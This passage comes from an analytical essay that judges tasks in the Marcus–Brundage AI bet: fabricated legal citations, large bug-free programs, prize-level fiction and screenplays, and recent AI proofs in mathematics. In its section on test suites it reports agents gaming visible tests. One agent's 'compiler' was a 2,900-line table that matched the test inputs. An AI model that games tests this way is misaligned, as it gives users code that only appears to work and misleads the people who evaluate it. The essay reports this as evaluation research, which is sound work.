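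Suppose a checker catches 97% of the invented citations in GPT-5.1's drafts. The share of citations that are invented would fall from 6.57% to about 0.2%, and the share of 20-citation briefs with at least one would fall from 74% to about 4%. The system would still have less than an even chance of writing 20 such briefs in a row with no invented citations, unless the checker or the model improved.

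Giving a model a search tool does not guarantee that it will use what it finds correctly. In an older study of over 200 legal questions, Stanford HAI reported that two research tools that search case law gave wrong information more than 17% of the time, and a third more than 34%. The published version gives a range of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A British prosecutor recently cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

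Fake cases may also give way to errors that are harder to detect. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who, after the other side found made-up quotations in a brief, admitted using AI to revise it without checking the result. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A crude automatic checker could easily make the same change.

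A checker that catches those errors has to work out what a court decided and compare that with the brief's description of the decision. This is much closer to the comprehension that Marcus wanted to test. So a system that uses a checker should get credit for a sound brief, but the absence of invented cases is weak evidence that it understands the law.

### What a brief needs besides real cases

A brief that cites only genuine cases can still lose. Hicks summarises research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Finding a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the case, because the concession contains nothing false that a lookup could catch.

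Harvey's broader Legal Agent Benchmark covers more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. Harvey grades the work against over 75,000 expert-written criteria, about 60 per task on average. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. That rule resembles the bet's, which also requires both quality and accuracy. But a long checklist is better for finding omissions than for measuring persuasion, because a brief could include everything the experts wanted and still leave its best argument until late in the document.

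### How a judge could rule today

For obituaries, the judges could choose 20 people who had died in the past month, some of them not very famous. The system should have access to interviews, records and old news reports, but not to published obituaries, because it could paraphrase those. A fact-checker would verify every claim in each piece and list any important omissions. Obituary editors would then read the pieces mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which. The standard for the prose is partly a matter of taste, which is a much bigger difficulty for the prize-level writing tasks.

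The judges would also have to decide what "obvious" means. If it covers only mistakes an ordinary reader would notice, the best current systems would probably pass, because they have low error rates and could look things up. The result is much less certain if it covers any mistake a fact-checker can find in an hour. The first definition is closer to the word's usual meaning, but it would let through inventions that are hard to spot. A sensible compromise would be to forgive a wrong date but fail an invented job, marriage or quotation. A pass seems more likely than not on that standard, though the judges would need to run the test before awarding it.

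For briefs, the judges could take 20 recent disputes and give the same files to the system and to experienced lawyers. Former judges would read both briefs for each dispute and pick the more persuasive one without knowing who wrote it, and a lawyer would read every cited case. If the pass mark were seven wins out of 20, a system as good as the lawyers would pass 94% of the time. A system with only a one-in-four chance of winning each dispute would still pass 21% of the time, so a test with more disputes would be better.

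On current evidence, the bet's judges should not yet give Brundage the point for briefs. A system with a good legal database can avoid citing invented cases if it checks every citation. But the needless concessions and dropped arguments that Harvey found are serious faults in a document that has to be cogent and persuasive. The judges should also fail a brief that cites a real case for something the court never decided. The bet's wording mentions only invented cases, but an invented ruling attributed to a real case would mislead a court just as badly.

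## Writing a large program without bugs

The sixth task requires a system to reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines, from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing libraries together. Success ought to be easier to judge here than with a legal brief, because a judge can run a program but has to read a brief closely to find out whether it is sound. But "bug-free", taken literally, makes this one of the strictest conditions in the bet.

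### What "bug-free" would mean

Suppose careful programmers leave one bug per 1,000 lines, a rate that many commercial teams would be happy with. A 10,000-line program then has ten bugs on average. If bugs fall independently, the chance that it has none is

$$e^{-10}\approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of writing one clean program, a programmer would have to get down to one bug per 14,400 lines. The task also says "reliably", and an even chance of 20 clean programs in a row would take one bug per 289,000 lines. Real bugs cluster in the difficult parts of a program, so clean programs are less rare than this, but no ordinary programmer works to such a standard.

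Nobody could confirm a pass either, because testing can reveal a bug but can't show that none remain. Even a small program accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Less thorough judges also make the task easier to pass. If testers catch each bug with a probability of one half, a program from our careful programmer will look bug-free about once in 150 attempts instead of once in 22,000.

What counts as a bug is also unclear. A speaker at an AI Engineer event defined it as any mismatch between what a program does and what its user expects, whether the fault lies in the code or in the specification. A hairdresser who asks for a booking system probably won't say what should happen when two customers pick the last slot at the same moment, but will call it a bug if both get it.

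### No more bugs than a person

Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the original wording "silly" and "untestable". It uses Marcus's older deadline and replaces "bug-free" with a requirement that the AI's program have no more bugs than a person's version. Traders gave this an 80% chance in July 2025.

The test is much easier to pass if the AI's program only needs to have no more bugs than a person's. If both average ten bugs, the AI passes about 54% of the time. An AI that averages five passes about 92% of the time, though it would write a bug-free program only about once in 150 attempts. The comparison is also less affected by imperfect testing, since testers who miss half the bugs will miss them in both programs.

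Comparing an AI with a human programmer requires choosing which programmer. The market's creator has in mind a median programmer at a large technology company, working on small or medium projects, so an AI can pass even if it can't write highly secure code or an efficient optimising compiler. The creator will also decide by subjective impression how many small bugs equal a significant one. Any judge would have to do something similar, because a dozen misaligned buttons are less serious than one lost payment.

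Manifold's version drops the rule about libraries as well, because its author couldn't tell what Marcus meant by it. Programmers use libraries all the time, so the market allows the AI to use them as much as people do. On a sensible reading of the bet, only lines the system writes itself count towards the 10,000. Judges can enforce a stricter reading by blocking downloads, and the two best-documented projects so far met that condition.

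### Rebuilding a program without its source code

One of those projects is Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark released in June 2026 and developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, and it gets documentation and some example tests, but no internet access or third-party libraries. The new program's output must match the original's exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that the AI can't pass with a table of stored answers.

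Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to a note under the result, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI reasonably calls this near-perfect, though it fails the bet as literally worded.

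Clark reported in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The successes included pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. One perfect run among many attempts doesn't make a system reliable, and the leading model at launch, Opus 4.7, scored 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

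The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that it had memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

A bigger difference from the bet is that the AI can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original. To see how gotree handles an empty file, for example, it can give gotree an empty file. It never has to work out what a user would want. It even has to reproduce the original's bugs, since a corrected output wouldn't match.

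### A compiler and an operating system

The other well-documented project is a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described the work in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000, using only Rust's standard library. It could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

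It also had plenty of faults:

- For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, its output was over 60 KB where the limit was 32 KB, so it called GCC, an established compiler, to do that part.
- Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of the translation, were still buggy.
- Its output was less efficient with every optimisation switched on than GCC's with every optimisation switched off.
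- It could build many projects but not all, so it couldn't simply replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner argued that as AI automates coding, design and stewardship become more important.

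Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that the agents used to judge their progress. He wrote that without a nearly perfect checker, Claude would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, but the agents got stuck on Linux, where all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a reference. He compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those files.

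In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that a team of agents had built an operating system "from a single prompt" for $916.92, using 93 subagents running Gemini 3.5 Flash. The system could run a version of the game Doom, but it had no floating-point arithmetic, sandboxing or complex multithreading. An earlier run had finished suspiciously fast because the agents were reading conversations from previous attempts, which Google's team had forgotten to clear.

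In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected that Google hadn't released the prompt, code or logs, so no outsider could check the claim. Small operating systems are common student projects and many are public, but Google didn't report checking for copied code. It also didn't say how many attempts it had made.

Rabanser and colleagues also called the "single prompt" misleading, because Google mentioned prompts of "many thousands of lines" later in the same post. This criticism may be slightly unfair, since in context Google seems to be describing the instructions that set up the agents' roles, not the request for an operating system. But those instructions would matter a lot if they included advice on how to design an operating system, and nobody outside Google can tell whether they did. As it stands, the project is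 weak evidence for the bet.

Program length, at least, is no longer much of an obstacle. One developer used AI to write 702,000 lines of experimental software for the Ethereum network in two weeks, according to *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks*. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called it "quite an impressive experiment" but listed significant caveats.

### Starting from a description

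Newer tests give the AI less to work from. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave it a written list of requirements, an exact description of the program's interface and an empty folder. The AI had two hours to write a program that passed every test, and it could not see the tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 tasks and passed at least 96% of the tests on each of the other two. The same model completed only 12 tasks with different software around it. There was only one run per task, so some of that gap may be luck.

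Those are strong results, but the researchers deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models had very likely seen in training. Some of the programs, such as a parser for configuration files, are probably also much shorter than 10,000 lines.

The closest published test to the hairdresser's situation comes from Replit, a platform where people build software by making requests to an agent. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products through 241 feature requests, about 14 per product. Another AI then operated each finished product in a browser, as a user would, following 544 test plans in all.

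The three best models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. A product has 32 plans on average. If each one had an independent 98% chance of success, only about

$$0.98^{32}\approx 0.52$$

of the products would work completely. The actual figure is a little better, presumably because failures cluster in the same builds. Progress has been fast, too. Over three releases of one family of models, the share of the public products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, and the cost of a build fell by more than half.

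| Test | What the AI had to work from | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MirrorCode | The original program, its documentation and example tests | 17 of 25 programs had a perfect run |
| Zero2Repo | Written requirements and an exact interface | 15 of 17 programs passed every test |
| ViBench 2.0 | A series of feature requests | At most 65% of builds passed every plan |

The programs and pass marks differ, so these results don't measure how much the missing guidance lowers performance. AI still does well without a reference program to copy, though Zero2Repo's requirements were far more exact than anything a non-expert would write.

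### Who writes the tests?

A non-expert won't supply a test suite, so the AI would have to write its own to find the bugs in a new program. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six models detailed specifications of 165 existing programs and asked for tests. They then ran those tests on copies of the programs, each with one planted fault. Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%.

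The same models were much better at writing the programs, and the best of these passed 93% of the reference tests. In one example, the specification required a command to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored the second one. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because its test used only one file. Access to the original program didn't help the models write better tests. They seem to have understood the specifications well enough, but often failed to think of the combinations that would expose a mistake.

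Good programmers also prevent problems that nobody has mentioned. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested eleven models on changes to real projects in which the maintainers later found a defect that the original request hadn't warned about. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the stated tasks, but 14.8% when they also had to avoid the later defect. The averages include weaker models, and the human programmers had also missed those defects at first. Still, a non-expert's request will leave out even more than a maintainer's.

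A ready-made test suite creates a different problem, since an agent can write code to pass the tests instead of building the program the user wants. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents see tests of individual features but hid tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones, especially when the program was large. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs, like a small version of Block's lookup table.

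### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification can show that a program does what it should on every possible input, whereas a test checks only one. The programmer states in a logical language exactly what the program must do and then proves that the code does it. A computer checks the proof, as it does with formalised mathematics.

People have done this at roughly the scale of the bet. In 2009 the team behind seL4, a small operating system kernel, published a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. A fault in any of those could still make the kernel behave incorrectly.

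The other limit is the specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof would then rule out every wrongly sorted list. It would not show whether the program finishes in a reasonable time, or whether the user wanted to sort customers by surname.

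For the booking system, someone has to write down the rule against double bookings before anyone can prove that the program obeys it. The hairdresser couldn't read that rule in logical notation, but could easily answer a question about an example. An AI could ask whether, if two people choose the last slot at almost the same time, the first should get it and the second should see an apology. Thinking of that question requires some understanding of what a hairdresser needs, which seems closer to what Marcus wanted to test than the ability to write the code.

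### How a judge could rule today

The judges could recruit ten customers who need software and can't program. Each would describe the program they want to the AI and, separately, to an experienced programmer. Half should talk to the AI first, since explaining an idea once makes it clearer the second time. Each project should be one that programmers expect to need more than 10,000 lines of code. Testers who don't know who wrote which version would try to break both, and the customers would use each for a week or two. The AI would pass if serious bugs were no more common in its programs than in the programmers'.

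Money is unlikely to be a problem. The bet's allowance of $1 million would pay for 50 of Carlini's compilers, so a system could build each program several times and keep the best version. But it would need good tests to tell which version was best, and current models are weaker at writing tests. The bet also allows ten weeks of a person's work. If an expert spent that time writing tests for each customer's program, the AI would no longer be working from a non-expert's description.

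A judge who requires bug-free code would have to fail the AI and nearly every human programmer. By the fairer standard of a good programmer, AI has not yet earned the point. Nobody has published a comparison like the one above, and a system that delivers a fully working web product 65% of the time would deliver five in a row only about 12% of the time. But success rates rose so fast in ViBench that a pass before the end of 2027 looks more likely than not, provided the judges accept a human standard for bugs.

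## Writing prize-level books and screenplays

The seventh task is to write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and the eighth is to write Oscar-calibre screenplays, both with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to achieve at least one of these or a Nobel-calibre discovery to win the bet. "Calibre" means the work doesn't have to win a prize, but it leaves open how good the work has to be and who decides.

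### Why the prizes can't settle it

The entry dates almost rule out an actual Pulitzer. Book entries for the 2027 prizes closed on 15 October 2026. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* places books published in 2027 in the 2028 competition, and those awards come after the bet's deadline. The guidelines don't mention AI, but they require the author to be a US citizen, permanent resident or longtime inhabitant, which a language model is not. According to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, book entrants will also have to disclose any use of AI from next year, as journalists have had to since 2024.

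The Oscars are stricter. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS®* (2026) makes a screenplay ineligible unless a human wrote it, and lets the Academy ask how a film used AI. Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the rules don't ban AI from film-making altogether. But the rules do exclude what the bet requires, a script with little or no human involvement. A script also has to be made into a film and shown in cinemas to win an Oscar, so voters never judge the writing on its own.

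Failing to win a prize wouldn't prove much. Makkai (2026), in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think*, draws on six recent stints as a judge, including one as chair of the 2026 Pulitzer fiction jury. The biggest prizes can get up to 600 valid entries for a panel of three or five, so the judges usually divide up the first round of reading. If five judges divide the entries at random, a book that four of them would have loved has a one in five chance of going to the fifth and getting no further.

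Panels also often make up their own criteria. Makkai mentions the best-executed book, the most innovative one, and the one everyone should still be reading in fifty years. AI might have a much better chance of meeting the first criterion than the other two. A sensible reading of "Pulitzer-calibre" is that a serious jury would have shortlisted the book, whether or not it won.

### Passages of 450 words

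The most careful blind comparison used short passages. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, nearly all with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree or studying for one. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen.

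For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the original version of the passage it would have to write.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human passage and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate comparison, they chose the one closer to the author's style.

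| How often readers chose the AI passage | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFA-trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models come from converting the study's odds ratios. When readers have to choose one of two passages and choose the AI one with probability $p$, the odds ratio is

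$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The experts' odds ratio for the quality of fine-tuned passages was 1.87, which works out to a preference of 58 to 42 rather than nearly two to one. The study's margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give more lopsided figures for the experts: 82.7% for the human passage against prompted models, and 62% for AI after fine-tuning. They may have counted each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges.

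As evidence for the bet, the study's main weakness is that the prompt already said what should happen. The original author had invented the characters and events, so the writers and models only had to write the prose. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so AI competed with talented people in their twenties and thirties trying to sound like Atwood, not with Atwood herself. The result also depends on just 30 pieces of AI writing, one from each fine-tuned model.

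Still, those models were from 2024, and fine-tuning one and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. The bet allows some such tailoring. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. AI can probably write a page that many people like as much as a good writer's.

### From a page to a book

A novel of 100,000 words is more than 200 times as long as one of those passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues used short passages partly because they thought a model could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words on its own, though they expected this to change.

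Weaker models fail in obvious ways when they write long works. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that in a typical story by LongWriter-Zero-32B, a small model built for long texts, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a seaside story that reads normally for eighteen chapters, but in the nineteenth becomes an unpunctuated string of words, including "resilience perseverance triumph achieved overcoming adversity".

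Stronger models have far less trouble writing at the required length. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, eleven times as long as GPT-4o-mini's. Software can also help keep a long story consistent. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had an agent keep a running record of the characters, past events and what the story still had to do. Neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the target length rose from 10,000 to 100,000 words.

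A book of consistent quality may still be mediocre, though. According to *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), a model can hold a book's structure together and still write prose that feels synthetic, explain its characters' motives too much, and resolve conflicts too directly. These flaws seem a more serious obstacle to a Pulitzer than a character's inconsistent eye colour, which an editor can correct in a minute. A novel in which everyone says what they feel has to be completely rewritten.

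In an August 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence reviewing the Pokémon forecast, Ajeya Cotra remarked on "how poor AI agents' writing still is". She was referring to write-ups of mathematical research, so the remark is little direct evidence about novels. Another forecast in the post is closer to the task. Cotra had given a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a long, first-rate work of interactive fiction, such as a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. This clearly hadn't happened by August.

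Non-fiction also requires gathering information. Fortune (2026) reports that the author Michael Lewis suggested that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, give the company's model all his messages and emails and let it write his biography. Altman replied that "it'd be a really bad book" and guessed that a good one might take a couple more years. Even in that experiment, the model would be given its material, whereas a Pulitzer-calibre biographer also persuades reluctant people to talk and checks what they say.

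There is less evidence on screenplays. In *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), more than 20 professional Chinese television writers scored AI scripts on a 12-point scale, but the test set consisted of 32 separate scenes. *CML-Bench* (2025) draws on excerpts from 100 classic scripts and measures whether the dialogue is coherent, the characters are consistent and the plot is reasonable, but not whether anyone would want to film the script.

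### Books that won prizes or lost them

Writing that involved AI has already won prizes, usually with a person doing much of the work. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists many examples. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which permits AI, classed 491 of its 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage. The number of winners who used AI means little unless we know what they used it for. The grand prize winner had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease.

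The closest example of a prize-winning AI-written novel is a Japanese web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a 2025 fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that AI had generated a large majority of it. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and changed its rules. AI can therefore already do most of the writing of a long story that people enjoy, at least in a popular genre, but the bet requires much more than that.

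Two disputes in 2026 involved more prestigious prizes:

- In September the Goncourt Academy dropped Thélyson Orélien's best-selling first novel from the longlist for France's top literary prize, after online allegations that he had used AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that he denied it and called the campaign against him racially motivated. In October his publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of working documents. Boréal said it still didn't know the extent of any AI use.
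- The Caine Prize for African Writing opened a review of its 2026 winner, a short story by Simbarashe Kundizeza, after the detection program Pangram flagged nearly all of it. Kundizeza denied using AI, and by 21 October the prize had announced no finding. Its rules for 2027 exclude AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026).

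Neither case can count in Brundage's favor while nobody knows what, if anything, AI wrote. Detectors may not help much. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram identified 97% of the passages from prompted models and flagged no human-written passages, but it identified only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models.

Three French entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for AI fiction, in October. Entrants have to disclose their tools and methods, according to The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France*, so the results should be easier to interpret. But the prize is for works that a person and an AI wrote together, and it launched without a jury or declared prize money, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

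### Is the book people prefer the better book?

Readers' preferences are arguably the only measure of literary merit we have. The Pulitzer itself goes to whatever a few people liked best that year. A blind test at least removes the effects of fame and publicity. If good readers consistently chose the AI's novel, anyone who still called it inferior would have to say what those readers had missed.

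Chakrabarty and Dhillon studied the reasons judges gave for their choices and found that lay readers mostly praised flow, clarity and ease of reading, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A deliberately difficult novel would lose lay readers' votes for qualities that might win over a jury. Lay readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for prompted passages and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts.

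The result can depend on who the readers are. Prompted models beat the human writers among general readers but lost by a wide margin among experts. The experts should count for more in this bet, because "Pulitzer-calibre" refers to a standard that juries of writers apply. But even an expert's opinion of one page is a poor guide to whether a 300-page book is worth reading.

Judges may mark a book down because they know a machine wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested this by giving about 250 readers short stories labelled as human, as AI or not at all. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But if the groups were about equal in size, the study could have missed a penalty for AI of up to 0.6 points.

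Experts may react more strongly. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of their writers that they had preferred AI passages, some began to define good writing by its process and intention instead of its quality. Dancey-Downs makes a similar argument about awards in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. That is a reasonable view of who deserves a prize, but the bet is only about how good the work is, so the jurors shouldn't know who wrote it.

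### What a fair trial would need

On current evidence, a judge should rule that AI has done neither task. A fine-tuned model can write a page as well as promising writers can if someone else supplies the plot. There seems to be no published blind comparison of a complete AI novel, biography or screenplay with human work of prize standard, so the judges would have to arrange one.

Organizers could mix five AI novels with ten that publishers have accepted but not yet released, including some by past finalists for major prizes. All fifteen should get the same copy-editing and layout. Five experienced prize jurors would read them without using AI detectors or knowing how many were by AI. Each would then say privately which ones belonged on a shortlist. At 250 words a minute, fifteen novels of 100,000 words take 100 hours to read, much less than Makkai describes for a real prize.

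Judging a single AI novel wouldn't be a reliable test. Suppose that each juror independently has a 60% chance of voting to shortlist a prize-level book and a 20% chance of voting for a merely competent one. If a book needs three of five votes, a prize-level book would fail about a third of the time. If the AI instead submits five books and at least two must be shortlisted, a system that writes prize-level books would pass 96% of the time and a merely competent one 3% of the time.

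The system should also choose its own five submissions. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that generating 100,000 words costs $3, so $1 million would pay for more than 300,000 drafts. In the ten weeks of work that the bet allows, one person could read about 60 of them and pick the best. An editor who did that would be making many of the decisions that the machine is supposed to make.

For non-fiction, the judges could borrow an idea from Lewis. He proposed that once he and Altman both think the model is good enough, he and the AI each write a book about Altman and the two books be compared. The human and the AI should get the same records and the same chance to interview people. For screenplays, professional screenwriters could read complete AI scripts alongside unproduced ones by Oscar nominees. This would be the cheapest of the three trials because scripts are much shorter than novels.

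## Making major discoveries and formalising published proofs

The ninth task is to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. The tenth is to formalise published proofs so that a computer can check them. Recent progress in mathematics is relevant to both, and most of it came after early September 2026, when Marcus estimated that AI had solved about zero of the ten tasks.

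### Four results from autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. When the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to almost all other complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the usual estimate of how many primes there are below $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis limits the error there to about 1.1 million.

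On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The hard one establishes a limit on a weighted count of primes. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would push the count over that limit, so none exist there, and by symmetry none exist to the left.

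Yang–Mills theory dates from 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Its quantum version describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have relied on it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. On 26 October OpenAI announced an AI proof that the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles, exists in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that this half was still open in late November.

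The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and had a Lean version of the proof the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result together with a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from local smoothing and concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new result covers every dimension.

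On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs came with Lean versions. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. If the table has $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ below, its determinant is $ad-bc$ and its permanent is $ad+bc$. For an $n \times n$ table both have $n!$ terms, but the determinant can be computed in roughly $n^3$ steps. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

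### How much people contributed

The human contribution is clearest for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge described it in the announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested a decisive step, repeating a construction about $\sqrt{X}$ times for a sum over primes up to $X$. The work took about six weeks, and its timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

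Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, which suggests Claude did most of the technical work. But choosing a promising direction is a large part of research, and very few people could have given Claude this direction, so it is hard to describe the work as having "little or no human involvement".

An earlier attempt seems to have involved much less steering. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of staff simply told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which is a real discovery but not one of Nobel Prize calibre.

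We could learn how much Alpöge mattered by giving the same model only the statement of the hypothesis and seeing whether it finds a proof again. The model would have to predate 20 November, since newer ones may have been trained on the published proof.

The five physicists and mathematicians who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Relying on earlier work shouldn't by itself count against the AI, because every human discovery relies on it too. But without proper credit it's difficult to tell how much of the proof is new.

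The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, present a similar problem. OpenAI's model proved that the equations can break down, making this the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

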